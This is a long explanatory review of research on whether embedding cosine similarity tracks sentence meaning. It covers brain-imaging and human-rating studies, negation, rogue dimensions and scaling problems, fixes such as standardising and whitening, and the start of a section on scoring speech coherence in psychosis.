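Sentences that share words usually share meaning. Two sentences about bees are likely to contain "hive" or "honey", which are unlikely to occur in a sentence about skiing. A measure that only counts shared words will therefore rank most pairs of sentences by similarity in roughly the same order as a measure of meaning would. This lexical-similarity confound affects any study that uses ordinary text to test whether a model represents sentence meaning.

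Fodor, Murawski and Suzuki (2025), in *When word order matters*, wrote 108 sentences in six groups of 18, each built from one base sentence, such as "the cameraman brought the equipment to the director". Some variants only add an adjective, like "the new equipment". Others add details such as the time or place, or replace the subject, verb or object. In the swapped variants, the same nouns change roles, as in "the director brought the cameraman to the equipment". A swapped pair shares nearly all its words but describes different events, while a sentence with added details has more new words but describes much the same event.

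The 108 sentences make 5,778 pairs. The real test is the 918 pairs within the six groups of 18 sentences (153 per group), because those pairs have similar vocabulary. The other 4,860 pairs combine sentences from different groups, which have mostly different words.

The researchers scanned 39 people and analysed 30, after excluding seven who did badly on questions about the sentences and two who moved too much. They used a 7-tesla scanner, more than twice as strong as the usual 3 tesla. Participants read the sentences one at a time, and most saw each sentence four times. The order was random, so slow drifts in the recording couldn't systematically make related sentences look alike. The researchers also used RSA, which has no training data for information to leak from.

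### Four ways of comparing two sentences

Fodor and colleagues compared four main kinds of model. A made-up pair of sentences, "the doctor buried the gravel" and "the gravel buried the doctor", can illustrate each one.

The simplest model averages the static vectors of a sentence's content words. This average ignores word order, so a sentence and its role-swapped version have a cosine similarity of 1.

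The comparison included five transformers that produce sentence embeddings, one of them from OpenAI. These models are sensitive to word order, so they give the two sentences different vectors, with a cosine similarity below 1 but typically still high.

For the semantic graph, a program converts each sentence into a network of labelled links. One link marks the doctor as the one who buries, and another marks the gravel as the thing buried. The similarity of two sentences depends on how many links their graphs share. Swapping the nouns removes both links.

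The hybrid model combines roles with word vectors. GPT-4 labels the parts of each sentence with up to eight roles, including the verb, the agent (who acts), the patient (who or what is acted on), the time and the location. The program then averages the static vectors within each role and compares the sentences role by role:

similarity = Σ w_r s_r / Σ w_r

Here s_r is 0.5 plus the cosine between the two sentences' vectors for role r, or zero if only one sentence has that role. The weight w_r is 3 for the verb, 2 for each of the main participants and 0.5 for details such as time and place. With the made-up vectors used earlier, "doctor" and "gravel" have a cosine of 0. The verb is the same in both sentences, so it contributes 3 × 1.5 = 4.5, while the agent and patient contribute 2 × 0.5 = 1 each. The total is 6.5, compared with 10.5 for two identical sentences, so the swap lowers the similarity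 by 38 percent.

### What the scans showed

The researchers ran the RSA separately for each participant, adjusting the rank correlations for differences in sentence length.

Across all 5,778 sentence pairs, every model correlated positively with activity in the language network. The correlations for the word average and the transformers differed by 0.001. The hybrid's correlation was 0.009 higher than the transformers', and the graph's was 0.043 higher than the hybrid's. The sentences in most pairs use different words, so a model can do fairly well on vocabulary alone.

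The matched pairs gave a different result. The table also includes similarity ratings from an online experiment, described below.

| Model | Correlation with the language network, matched pairs | Correlation with people's ratings, matched pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Word average | −0.204 | 0.437 |
| Transformers (mean of five) | −0.045 | 0.639 |
| Semantic graph | 0.047 | 0.533 |
| Role-tagged hybrid | 0.070 | 0.698 |

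A negative correlation means that the sentence pairs a model rates as most similar tend to evoke the least similar brain responses. Suppose the word average gives a similarity of 1.0 to a swapped pair, 0.8 to a pair that differs by a few added details and 0.7 to a pair with different verbs. If the brain similarities for these pairs are 0.1, 0.3 and 0.2, the model gives its highest score to the pair with the lowest brain similarity, and the rank correlation is −0.5.

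The correlation is negative partly because Fodor and colleagues wrote many of the sentences so that pairs with the most words in common would differ in meaning. Any model that relies on vocabulary will order such pairs badly. A value as low as −0.204 is still good evidence that the brain's responses reflect more than vocabulary, but it doesn't mean that the brain ignores words, or that word averages would correlate negatively with brain activity for ordinary text. The transformers' correlation of −0.045 is close to zero, so among sentences with similar words, their similarity scores predicted almost nothing about how similar the brain's responses were.

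All four correlations are small, which is normal for RSA on individual people's scans, and the gaps between models are more informative than the values. The hybrid beat the transformers by 0.115, and the transformers beat the word average by 0.159. Both differences were highly significant across the 30 participants. Fodor and colleagues had preregistered this order as their prediction, but made no prediction for the graph. They departed from their plan in a few ways. For instance, they analysed the middle three seconds of each sentence's time on screen instead of the last three, because participants said they had more time than they needed. The planned window gave similar but weaker results.

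Models that compared only the sentences' grammatical trees correlated poorly with brain activity, apparently because "the cameraman brought the equipment to the director" keeps the same tree when its nouns swap places. Information about which noun fills which role improved the match.

The researchers also tested the layers of Llama 3 separately. The two earliest layers had large negative correlations, like the word average, and the next two had slightly positive ones, close to the hybrid's. Later layers had moderately negative correlations. Reporting only the best layer might have suggested that Llama 3 matched the brain as well as the hybrid did. But the early layers seemed mostly to reflect sentence length and how the sentences looked on the screen. After the researchers controlled for similarity in the visual cortex, the best layer across all pairs was around layer 28 instead of layer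 2.

### What people and GPT-4 said about the same sentences

Fodor and colleagues recruited 502 people online to rate how similar the sentences were in meaning, on a scale from 1 to 7, and kept the ratings of 486. Each matched pair received about 22 ratings, and the raters agreed closely.

Transformers look much better by this standard. Their similarities correlated with the ratings at 0.639 for the matched pairs, not far behind the hybrid. Across all pairs, they had the highest correlation of the four models, at 0.568. They still overestimated the similarity of swapped pairs compared with people's ratings, while the hybrid slightly underestimated it.

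The researchers then asked GPT-4 to rate the similarity of each pair directly. Its ratings correlated with people's at 0.838 for the matched pairs, higher than any other method. GPT-4 is a transformer, and it also supplied the role labels for the hybrid. So a transformer can work out who brought what to whom, but the cosine similarity between two sentence embeddings reflects this only partly. This may be the experiment's most useful result for anyone who wants to measure semantic processing with embeddings.

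For the matched pairs, people's ratings barely correlated with activity in the language network, and the correlation fell between those of the transformers and the hybrid. This is awkward because, if the activity patterns reflect what the sentences mean, we would expect careful human judgements of meaning to predict them at least as well as a formula with hand-picked weights.

Fodor and colleagues attribute this partly to differences between the tasks. The raters saw many similar pairs side by side, with instructions to consider the individual words as well as the overall idea, while the people in the scanner read one sentence at a time. The raters and the scanned participants were also different people. These explanations are reasonable but untested. The brain activity might instead reflect something narrower than meaning that the role-based models happen to capture, such as which kind of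 noun comes first.

### The reviewers' objections

The journal *eLife* published *When word order matters* with the reviewers' reports and the researchers' replies. The editors called the evidence solid but noted that the sentences were highly controlled and that some analyses could be more thorough.

The researchers calculated a separate correlation for each transformer and averaged the five correlations. One reviewer mistakenly thought they had averaged the embeddings, and objected that this could blur what each transformer represents, since their designs and training differ. The individual results were also similar, with negative correlations for the matched pairs in every transformer they tested except DefSent.

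A more serious objection was that a low RSA score might reflect the use of cosine similarity more than the model itself, because transformer embeddings have many dimensions and spread unevenly across them. Fodor and colleagues had already standardised each dimension to reduce this problem. For the revised version, they repeated the analysis with a distance measure meant to be insensitive to the number of dimensions. The results were broadly the same, with somewhat lower correlations for some transformers.

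The reviewer also argued that a low score doesn't show that transformers fail to represent sentence structure, and the researchers agreed. They claim only that the similarities between the embeddings differ from those between the brain's responses. An encoding model might still extract the information about roles, but a clinical score, like RSA, uses the embeddings unchanged.

The same reviewer thought the sentences weren't controlled enough, because many matched pairs differ in more than one way. A stricter design would change a single element, as in "the boy kicked the ball" and "the ball kicked the boy". Fodor and colleagues replied that they wanted sentences between such minimal pairs and natural text, complex enough to compare several kinds of change at once. They acknowledge that their sentences are few, similar in structure and not representative of ordinary speech. All are single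 clauses in the active voice, without pronouns or names.

Another reviewer asked for a separate analysis of each type of pair, especially the swapped ones. The researchers declined because analyzing one type alone would leave far fewer pairs and remove the comparisons between types that distinguish the models. Their point about statistical power is fair, but it means the evidence for the role of the swapped pairs comes mainly from plots of the similarities, which show that the word average and the transformers make swapped pairs too similar.

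The models also calculate similarity in different ways, so it is hard to know whether a model's result comes from its representation or its formula. The same semantic graphs correlated poorly with the brain when the researchers compared them with a different formula. A second hybrid, which took its roles from the graphs instead of from GPT-4, also did poorly. Fodor and colleagues accept that each result applies to a model paired with a particular similarity measure. Their experiment therefore shows that two particular role-based models ordered these sentences better than the transformers did, not that role-based models in general resemble the brain.

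The scans may also partly reflect how the sentences looked. Sentences with the same words look alike on a screen, and the graph's correlation for the matched pairs was highest in the visual cortex. The researchers responded by controlling for each pair's similarity in the visual cortex. The four models kept their order on the matched pairs, but the transformers' correlations fell much more than those of the graph and the hybrid. Across all pairs, where one of the transformers had previously done best, both now scored below the graph and the hybrid. The reviewer still listed the visual confound as a weakness after the revision, because the control also lowered the structure-based models' correlations outside the visual cortex.

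### Studies in which sentence embeddings did better

Other researchers have found that sentence-level models match brain activity better than models of single words. In *Deep Artificial Neural Networks Reveal a Distributed Cortical Network* (2021), Anderson and colleagues compared a neural network's representations of whole sentences with averaged word vectors. The sentence representations matched brain activity significantly better in the left temporal cortex and in the inferior temporal gyrus on both sides. In *Deep neural networks reveal topic-level representations of sentences in medial prefrontal cortex* (2022), Acunzo, Low and Fairhall trained a network to sort Wikipedia sentences into 64 topics. Its representations also did better than averaged word vectors in several areas, but this advantage could come from the topic training and not from combining words into sentences.

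Fairhall (2024), in *Sentence-level embeddings reveal dissociable word- and sentence-level cortical representation*, used a stricter control on brain data from 64 people who read 240 general-knowledge questions in Italian, such as which Spanish city has the Alhambra. Fairhall computed an OpenAI embedding of each question and another of the same question with its words in random order. Because the model and the words were the same, any difference between the two embeddings depends on word order. The scrambled embeddings were also a tougher baseline than averages of single-word vectors, because they matched the brain data better.

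The embeddings of the intact questions matched brain activity 20 to 25 percent better than those of the scrambled questions. The gain was similar across most areas that process meaning and a little smaller in areas that respond to places. Fairhall notes that most of the match remained after scrambling. This agrees fairly well with Kauf and colleagues, whose scores fell by 8 to 24 percent when they changed the word order, even though Fairhall used RSA, which has no test split that could leak information.

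Fairhall's gain of 20 to 25 percent is compatible with the negative correlations for transformers in the role-swapping experiment, partly because the two studies used different baselines. Fodor and colleagues also found that transformers beat the word average on the matched pairs, so both studies show that sentence embeddings add something to vocabulary. But the transformers did worse than a model that represents roles explicitly, a comparison Fairhall didn't make.

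The pairs of sentences differed as well. Fairhall's questions came from four categories (people, places, objects and school knowledge), with 60 questions in each. About three-quarters of the resulting 28,680 pairs combine questions from different categories, so a model can order most pairs correctly by topic alone. A model that recorded only whether two questions belonged to the same category matched the brain better than the full embeddings did. Fairhall's explanation is that differences between categories dominate RSA, while the finer details in the embeddings are imperfect and add noise.

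When Fairhall compared only questions within a category, intact embeddings still beat scrambled ones in several areas, including the left middle temporal gyrus. This comparison is the closest equivalent to the matched pairs, but two questions about places still usually have different words. None of the questions had a counterpart with the roles reversed, so the experiment did not require the embeddings to distinguish who did what to whom.

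Scrambling a sentence destroys its roles, but it also breaks up phrases and removes the context that shows which sense of a word is meant. Fodor and colleagues suggest that transformers may have beaten static vectors in earlier brain studies because they can tell apart the senses of ambiguous words. Fairhall's gain could have the same cause. A role-swapped sentence tests something else, because "cameraman" and "director" keep their usual senses whichever of them is carrying the equipment.

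## Whether cosine similarity measures meaning

Clinical similarity scores depend on the claim that the cosine between two embeddings tracks how close two words or sentences are in meaning. The role-swapping experiment gave one reason to doubt this, since transformers gave high cosines to sentences that put the same nouns in different roles. Researchers have also tested the claim against people's ratings, reading times and brain responses. Cosines carry some information about meaning, but often less than the embeddings they come from.

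### Agreement with people's ratings

The simplest test is to compare cosine similarity with people's ratings of how similar two words are. *Problems with Cosine as a Measure of Embedding Similarity* (Zhou, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2022) used crowd ratings, from 1 to 10, of pairs of words that each appeared in a sentence. Cosines between BERT's embeddings explained 44 percent of the variance in the ratings (a correlation of about 0.67), which is respectable for a formula with no fitted weights.

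Cosines did less well at distinguishing between senses of the same word. Experts had labelled "carry", for example, as having different meanings in "you must carry your camping gear" and "sound carries well over water". When Zhou and colleagues counted every cosine above 0.8 as "same meaning", the results matched the experts' labels 66 percent of the time, compared with about 50 percent for guessing.

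These results also depend on what people mean by "similar". *SimLex-999* (Hill, Reichart and Korhonen, 2014) distinguishes similarity, as between "cup" and "mug", from association, as between "coffee" and "cup", which go together but are different kinds of thing. It showed that WordSim-353, a popular older set of ratings, confused the two. In WordSim-353, "coffee" and "cup" scored 6.8 out of 10, higher than "car" and "train". Its creators had also told raters to treat opposites as similar.

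Hill and colleagues therefore had 500 native English speakers rate 999 word pairs for similarity alone. The speakers' ratings were fairly consistent, with a correlation of 0.67 between raters according to *Semantic Similarity from Natural Language and Ontology Analysis* (2017). Every model that Hill and colleagues tested, including word2vec, captured association better than similarity and fell well below the human level of agreement. The problem had looked almost solved on WordSim-353, where one earlier model's correlation with the average ratings was 0.71, higher than the 0.61 between pairs of raters.

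Confusing association with similarity matters more for some clinical purposes than for others. If a clinician wants to know whether a patient is staying on topic, association is probably the right thing to measure, since "coffee" followed by "cup" is coherent. If the clinician wants to know whether the patient still knows what a cup is, a high cosine between "cup" and "coffee" is misleading.

### Reading times, the N400 and fMRI

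If cosine similarity tracks something that readers compute, it should help predict how people respond to words, even after accounting for surprisal. *Modeling semantic association in self-paced reading with language model embeddings* (Østergaard, Enevoldsen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difference between semantic association and surprisal with sentences from an older experiment. A hiker with cold, wet feet vows never again to buy a cheap pair of something, and most readers expect "boots". "Sandals" and "jeans" are both surprising, but "sandals" is still related to feet, and people's brains respond to the two words differently.

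The usual measure of this response is the N400, a negative shift in scalp voltage that peaks about 400 milliseconds after a word. It is larger for words that are rare, unpredictable or out of place. *Large Language Models as Distributional Baselines for Language Tasks* reports that researchers still debate whether the size of the N400 depends on how predictable a word is or on how related the word is to its context.

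Early results with embeddings were encouraging. Broderick et al. (2018) used ordinary narrative speech instead of specially constructed sentences, and found a more negative brain response to words whose vectors were less similar to those of the preceding words. But unrelated words are usually also hard to predict, so a fair test has to include predictability. *Strong Prediction* (Michaelov, Bardolph and colleagues, 2024) compared surprisal from GPT-3 with the cosine similarity between a sentence's final word and the rest of the sentence, using GloVe and fastText vectors. *Cognitive Computational Neuroscience of Language* reports that surprisal explained the N400 better.

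That overview also describes a study by Lopopolo and Rabovsky in which surprisal helped to explain the N400, and so did how far a network's representation of the whole sentence's meaning shifted when a new word arrived. So the N400 may well reflect more than predictability, but the cosine between static vectors could be a poor way to measure the rest.

Østergaard and colleagues ran the most thorough of these tests on natural text. They analysed EEG recordings of 56 people who read seven Dutch texts of about 600 words each, one word at a time and at their own pace. They calculated the cosine between each content word and its context in ten ways. Some versions used word2vec and others a sentence embedding model, and the context ranged from one preceding content word to the whole text so far. For each version, they ran one regression on the N400 and another on reading times, both of which also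 included the word's predictability.

Of the 20 regressions, 18 favoured no effect of the cosine. The other two favoured an effect at odds of less than 3 to 1, which the researchers call "anecdotal" evidence. One was for the N400 and went in the expected direction. The other suggested that people read related words more slowly, whereas earlier studies that found an effect had mostly found faster reading. The estimated effect on the N400 was in the expected direction with sentence embeddings, reversed with averages of all the word2vec vectors, and close to zero with averages of content words only.

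Østergaard and colleagues consider sentence embeddings promising. This seems generous for two weak results out of 20, but word2vec may have failed partly because the mean of several hundred word vectors carries little information about any particular topic. On single sentences, both kinds of embedding had separated related words from unrelated ones. The versions closest to a clinical score, which used only the last one or two content words, had no reliable effect either. These results come from one Dutch collection and two embedding models, so a different collection or other models might give a clearer answer.

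fMRI provides better evidence that embeddings contain information beyond surprisal. In *Interpreting Brain Responses to Language with Sparse Features from Language Models* (2026), adding selected language-model features to surprisal substantially improved predictions of activity in language areas while people listened to stories. Content-related features helped more in temporal areas than in frontal ones. But the study used regression, so this result doesn't show that cosine similarity would capture the same information.

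### Opposites and negation

"Happy" and "sad" occur in much the same contexts, so a model trained on word contexts gives them similar vectors. In *Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?*, Diera and Scherp (2026) checked whether this still happens in transformers, using pairs of words from WordNet, a database of relations between words. In GPT-2 and Llama 3.1, synonyms and opposites had nearly the same cosine similarities, which were close to 1 in the middle layers.

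The models nevertheless represent the difference. Diera and Scherp trained a simple linear classifier on the models' activations to recognise how two words are related, and its accuracy for opposites reached 0.98 in the best layer of Llama 3.1. The comparison slightly favours the classifier, because its input came from a short sentence in which the model had processed both words together, while the cosines came from each word on its own. Still, a clinical program that calculates cosines would miss information that a simple classifier can find.

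Negation causes a similar problem for sentences. *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (2025) notes that "I go to school" and "I do not go to school" have a high cosine similarity. In an extreme example from *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026), a long sentence says that funding may be available for some grants. Its cosine similarity was 0.96 with a version that says "may very well be available" and 0.98 with a negated version. The researchers chose this example to make a point, but the pattern is common enough to need an explanation.

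*Similarity Gates Approve Reversals* (Frias, 2026) gives convincing evidence that cosine similarity tracks shared words better than meaning. Negating a sentence usually changes a word or two, while a faithful paraphrase replaces most of them, so a test that compares negations with paraphrases mixes up wording and meaning. Frias wrote 80 pairs of sentences that varied wording and meaning separately, then tested nine configurations of sentence encoders on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. All nine scored 0.975 or higher at separating pairs with many shared words from pairs with few. With the number of shared words held constant, they scored between 0.44 and about 0.8 at separating reversed from preserved meaning.

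Keuren, Ponsen and Bagheri (2026) also found wide differences between encoders. In *Finding Meaning in Embeddings*, they inserted either "not" or an article such as "the" at random places in Dutch and English sentences, and measured how much the cosines for the two changes overlapped. An overlap of 0 means the encoder separates the two changes completely, and 1 means it doesn't separate them at all. A Dutch version of BERT scored 0.02 on short Dutch phrases, but two other encoders scored at least 0.94 on every set of sentences. Many of the altered sentences were ungrammatical, and most of the encoders were several years old, so these results probably make current models look somewhat worse than they are.

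Negation is therefore only partly solved. The best encoders can distinguish a reversal of meaning from a paraphrase fairly well when the wording is matched, but others do no better than chance, and researchers have to test an encoder to know which kind they have. The vector often does contain information about negation. *Similarity Is Not Logic* (2026) examined the text encoder of a model that matches captions to images and found that adding "not" moved the vectors of different concepts in much the same direction, but the similarity score did not reflect this shift.

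### When a few numbers dominate the cosine

A cosine is a sum with one term for each number in the vectors, so one very large number can outweigh the rest. Suppose every word vector in the earlier made-up example also had a fourth number, 10. "Doctor" would become (2, 1, 2, 10) and "gravel" (2, −2, −1, 10), and their cosine would rise from 0 to 100/109, or 0.92. "Doctor" would still be closer to "nurse", with a cosine of 0.99. But if the fourth number depended on a word's position in the text, and were 2 for "nurse" and still 10 for the other two, the cosine of "doctor" and "nurse" would be 0.74, and "gravel" would be closer to "doctor" than "nurse" would be.

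Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, found that a few dimensions with unusually large values can dominate cosine similarity in transformers, and called them rogue dimensions. They calculated cosines for 500,000 random pairs of words from Wikipedia and measured how much each of the 768 dimensions contributed. They then removed the largest contributor and checked how well the new cosines explained the original ones.

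| Model and layer | Average cosine of random pairs | Share from the largest dimension | Variance in the cosines still explained without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| word2vec | 0.13 | 3% | 99.8% |
| GloVe | 0.10 | 11% | 99% |
| GPT-2, layer 12 | 0.89 | 76% | 82% |
| RoBERTa (a variant of BERT), layer 12 | 0.75 | 66% | 57% |
| BERT, layer 11 | 0.51 | 88% | 5% |

In one layer of BERT, one of the 768 dimensions mostly determined which words counted as similar. For GPT-2, removing the top three dimensions cut the explained variance to 23 percent. The static embeddings did not have this problem, so newer models may not always give better similarity scores.

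The rogue dimensions carried little meaning. They responded strongly to full stops and to the first word of the input. In most layers of GPT-2, the first words of different texts had an average cosine similarity above 0.99. Setting the rogue dimensions to zero barely changed which word GPT-2 predicted next, although it had a larger effect in BERT.

We don't know exactly how much this problem affects current models. Diera and Scherp found near-identical cosines in Llama 3.1, which suggests that the internal layers of newer models still have it, but they did not check whether individual dimensions were responsible. Models that learn from cosines during training are less prone to the problem, because an oversized dimension would hurt their training score.

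Cosine similarity also tends to underestimate similarity in meaning for common words. Zhou and colleagues divided their pairs of sentences into ten groups by how often the shared word occurs in BERT's training text. In the most frequent group, people judged that the word had the same meaning in 54 percent of the pairs, but the cosine cut-off gave only 25 percent. The vectors for a frequent word are more spread out across its different contexts, which could lower their cosines with each other. The effect was fairly small for pairs of different words, where frequency explained only 6 percent of the variance in cosines. It persisted after the team controlled for people's ratings, but adding frequency to a regression raised the explained variance in those ratings only from 44.3 to 44.6 percent.

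Patients who rely on common words such as "thing" and "go" might therefore get lower scores than people who say much the same with rarer words. Zhou and colleagues tested only BERT, and the 2026 tests of newer models did not cover word frequency.

### Why stretching an embedding changes its cosines

Steck and colleagues found that training may not determine cosine similarities at all. This is a more fundamental problem than rogue dimensions, which better engineering might remove.

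Many models learn two sets of vectors and use only the dot products between them. Word2vec, for example, learns one vector for each word and another for each context word, and a high dot product means that the word and context word are likely to occur together. Suppose two words have the vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1). Their cosine is 0 because the products of their coordinates, 1 and −1, cancel out. A context vector of (2, 1) has a dot product of 3 with the first word and 1 with the second.

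Multiplying the first number of each word vector by 3 gives (3, 1) and (3, −1). Their dot product is 9 − 1 = 8 and both lengths are √10, so their cosine is 8/10, or 0.8. Dividing the first number of the context vector by 3 compensates for this change, giving (2/3, 1). Its dot products with the word vectors are 2/3 × 3 + 1 = 3 and 2/3 × 3 − 1 = 1, the same as before. The model therefore makes the same predictions, although the cosine between the two words has risen from 0 to 0.8.

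In general, if D is a diagonal matrix of stretching factors, then for any word vector v and context vector c,

(Dv) · (D⁻¹c) = v · c

Steck and colleagues proved that this freedom exists in a type of linear model for recommending products, depending on the penalty used in training. If the penalty applies only to the combined predictions, every choice of D is equally good. When the vectors are as long as the list of items, one choice makes the cosine between every pair of different items exactly zero. If the penalty applies to the two sets of vectors separately, as is common in deep learning, the solution is unique apart from rotations, which don't affect cosines. Even then, nobody has shown that this scaling is the best one for capturing meaning.

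"Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?" (Steck et al., 2024) tests only linear models. It predicts similar or worse problems in deep networks, because different layers can have different penalties. In practice, word2vec's cosines agree with people's ratings quite well, so training evidently tends to settle on a reasonable scaling, but the proof shows that this isn't guaranteed.

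The example also helps explain why a sentence and its negation can have a high cosine similarity. Suppose the first number represents a sentence's topic and the second represents whether it affirms or denies something. Then (3, 1) and (3, −1) are a statement and its opposite, but their cosine is 0.8 because the topic number is three times as large as the other. In *The Proxy Presumption*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) make this argument about social science, where researchers use distances between embeddings to measure things like novelty. Two papers on the same topic can have similar embeddings even if one makes a completely new point.

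### Why a good brain score doesn't validate the cosine

An encoding model also predicts a voxel's response with a dot product, taken between a word's vector and the voxel's weights, so the context vector in the example could equally be a voxel's weights. With weights of 2 and 1, the model predicts a response of 3 to the first word and 1 to the second. If we stretch the embedding by tripling every word's first coordinate, the regression finds weights of 2/3 and 1 and predicts the same responses.

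This works for more than stretching. Let X be the table of embeddings, with a row for each recording, and let M be any invertible matrix, which may stretch the dimensions, rotate them or mix them together. If W is the table of weights that ordinary least squares finds for X, then M⁻¹W is the best table for the changed embeddings XM, because

(XM)(M⁻¹W) = XW

The predictions for held-out recordings are also identical if there are enough recordings to determine the weights. Summing the word vectors within a scan doesn't change this, because applying M before or after the sum gives the same result.

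Stretching a dimension does affect ridge regression, because ridge regression penalises large weights. In the example, the stretched dimension needs a weight of 2/3 instead of 2, so its penalty falls from 4 to 0.44. The regression can then rely on that dimension more, which shifts its predictions a little. Shrinking a dimension a hundredfold would raise the penalty for using it ten thousandfold, which could effectively remove it from the predictions. But the regression can largely compensate for moderate changes, especially with plenty of data and a small penalty. Standardising every dimension before fitting undoes any stretching completely.

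Cosines, however, can change when M is applied to the vectors. For any two words whose vectors don't lie along the same line, M can be chosen to give any cosine between −1 and 1. Two embeddings could therefore predict brain activity equally well even if the word pairs with high cosines in one have low cosines in the other. So high neural predictivity, even close to the noise ceiling, doesn't validate a cosine score.

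Real embeddings are not arbitrary, and on average a model that has learned a lot about meaning may have both good brain predictions and sensible cosines. But the evidence that its cosines are sensible would still come from comparing them with people's judgements, and the brain score would add little. In the 43-model comparison, for example, models that judged sentence similarity better did not have higher brain scores. Brain scores and cosines may also depend on different information. A cosine uses every direction in an embedding, but *A Low-Rank Space Captures Linear Alignment Between LLM and Human Neural Activity* reports that a small number of directions capture the embedding's linear match with brain activity.

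Representational similarity analysis (RSA) fits no weights, and multiplying the embedding matrix X by a matrix M generally changes its result, so it can provide evidence about cosine similarity. The positive correlations in Fodor's comparison of six fMRI datasets are probably the best brain evidence that distances between embeddings are meaningful. But for role-swapped sentences and others that shared most of their words, the correlation for transformers was close to zero.

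In the role-swapping study, Fodor and colleagues standardised each dimension before calculating similarities, so their results apply to a corrected cosine and may not apply to the raw one in a clinical program. The brain data can also be skewed, because a few voxels with large responses can dominate the similarity between two patterns of activity, much as rogue dimensions dominate a cosine. A low RSA score may therefore be partly due to the brain measure.

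### Repairs and what they cost

Several corrections to cosine similarity take only a few lines of code to add to a clinical program. Timkey and van Schijndel compared four of them by how well the corrected similarities matched people's ratings of word pairs, including the SimLex-999 pairs.

The simplest repair is centring, which subtracts the average vector from every word's vector and so removes any large number that all words share, like the 10 in the example above. It substantially improved the match with ratings in most models but did little for the final layer of GPT-2, where the rogue dimensions also vary a lot from word to word. Standardising also divides each dimension by its standard deviation. It worked best overall and improved the match everywhere except in BERT's early layers. After standardising, the late layers matched the ratings as well as the middle layers or better, so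 the apparent loss of word meaning in late layers had come mostly from the cosine measure.

Both repairs calculate averages from a reference collection of text, so the scores depend on that collection. Using a patient's own transcript would be a mistake. If someone talks about their garden for five minutes, the average vector mostly represents gardens, and subtracting it removes the shared topic that a coherence score is supposed to detect. A large collection of ordinary speech is safer, but it has to be the same for patients and volunteers.

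The third repair subtracts the average and then removes the few directions in which the vectors vary most. It generally helped, but not in the final layers of GPT-2 and RoBERTa, and the result depends heavily on how many directions are removed. The fourth replaces the numbers in each vector with their ranks, so an extreme value such as 180 counts only as the highest of 768 ranks. This needs no reference text and helped in every layer, though often less than standardising did.

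Whitening is a stronger version of standardising that also removes the correlations between dimensions. It has a useful mathematical property. If Σ is the covariance matrix of the centred vectors, the dot product of two whitened vectors is a Σ⁻¹ bᵀ (with a and b written as rows). Changing every vector by M changes the covariance matrix to MᵀΣM, and

(aM)(MᵀΣM)⁻¹(bM)ᵀ = a Σ⁻¹ bᵀ

The two Ms cancel, so whitened cosines are the same for every invertible linear version of an embedding. This removes the arbitrariness that Steck and colleagues identified, but it doesn't guarantee that the result is closer to meaning. Whitening weights every direction equally, including directions that contain mostly noise. It also requires a good estimate of Σ, which has 295,296 distinct entries for vectors of 768 numbers. A few dozen short transcripts are far too little data to estimate it well.

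Researchers can also keep cosine similarity and examine what produces a given score. *Revisiting Cosine Similarity via Normalized ICA-transformed Embeddings* (Yamagiwa, Oyama and Shimodaira, 2024) rotates embeddings onto axes that people can often interpret. The cosine is then a sum of terms, each showing how much meaning two words share along one axis. A clinician could use this to see whether a high score came from medical vocabulary or from something irrelevant. But someone has to interpret the axes, and the method explains a bad score without correcting it.

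Steck and colleagues suggest training models on cosines directly, or comparing items in the original data instead of in the embedding. Many sentence encoders are already trained on cosines, so training has at least shaped their cosines. Developers can also train an encoder to make a particular distinction. *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* fine-tuned an encoder on sets of three sentences, written by a language model, so that negated and hedged statements end up further from plain ones.

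Learning the similarity measure is probably the most powerful fix, because a regression or a fine-tuned model can use information that plain cosine misses. But the training examples then define what counts as similar. If they are tidy written sentences, the measure may behave unpredictably on the speech of someone who stops mid-sentence, repeats words or invents them. Fitting it to patients' speech instead would require many transcripts rated by clinicians. It may be easier to ask a large language model for a rating. Fodor and colleagues did this with GPT-4, and its ratings matched people's better than any embedding did. However, a fixed formula is easier to reproduce and inspect than a large model that its developer may replace.

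Li and colleagues recommend checking the measure, whichever fix a researcher chooses. A valid score should agree with other measures of the same thing and add information beyond simpler measures, such as word count. It should also stay the same when only irrelevant features of the text change. They suggest using a language model to rewrite each text so that it loses the quality of interest but keeps its topic, then subtracting the rewritten version's score from the original's. For a patient's description of a picture, the rewritten version might keep the people and objects but lose the order of ideas. If the cosine score hardly changed, most of the original score would have come from the picture's content.

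## Scoring the coherence of speech in psychosis

People with psychosis lose touch with reality, for example by hearing voices or holding delusions. Some, particularly those with schizophrenia, also talk in a way that listeners can't follow. Clinicians call this incoherence and treat it as a sign of disordered thinking. They usually rate it by ear, which takes training and leaves room for disagreement, so researchers have tried for nearly two decades to calculate it from embeddings.

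*Modeling Incoherent Discourse in Non-Affective Psychosis* (2020) quotes a patient whose speech shows why coherence is hard to score. The patient explains that people can't feel joy when they are tense, then remarks that the listener looks stupid and adds, "Therefore, I already have conned you." The patient uses connecting words such as "when", "then" and "therefore", but the thoughts don't connect. The patient also repeats the words "joy", "feel" and "tension", so a program that compares neighbouring words would probably give much of this passage a high coherence score.

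### From a transcript to a score

In 2007 Elvevåg and colleagues applied latent semantic analysis (LSA), a 1990s method for making static embeddings, to the speech of people with schizophrenia. LSA counts how often each word occurs in each of many thousands of passages, then compresses each word's counts to a few hundred numbers using singular value decomposition, a close relative of principal component analysis. On average, the patients' words were less similar to each other than those of healthy people. The 2023 review *Linguistic findings in persons with schizophrenia* reports that the two groups could be told apart with 80 percent accuracy.

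The best-known version of the score comes from Bedi, Carrillo and colleagues (2015), in *Automated analysis of free speech predicts psychosis onset in high-risk youths*. They processed each interview in five steps:

1. Remove the punctuation, split the transcript into phrases and reduce each word to its dictionary form.
2. Replace each word with its LSA vector, learned from a collection of educational texts.
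3. Average the vectors within each phrase.
4. Calculate the cosine between each phrase and the next one (first-order coherence), or the one after that (second-order coherence).
5. Summarise all the cosines from the interview, for example by their mean or their minimum.

The made-up vectors from earlier illustrate the last three steps. Suppose a patient's first phrase contains "doctor" and "nurse", the second only "nurse" and the third only "gravel". The first phrase's average vector is (1.5, 1.5, 2). Its cosine with the second phrase is 0.97, and the cosine between the second and third is −0.44. The mean first-order coherence is therefore 0.26 and the minimum is −0.44. The second-order coherence, between the first and third phrases, is −0.23.

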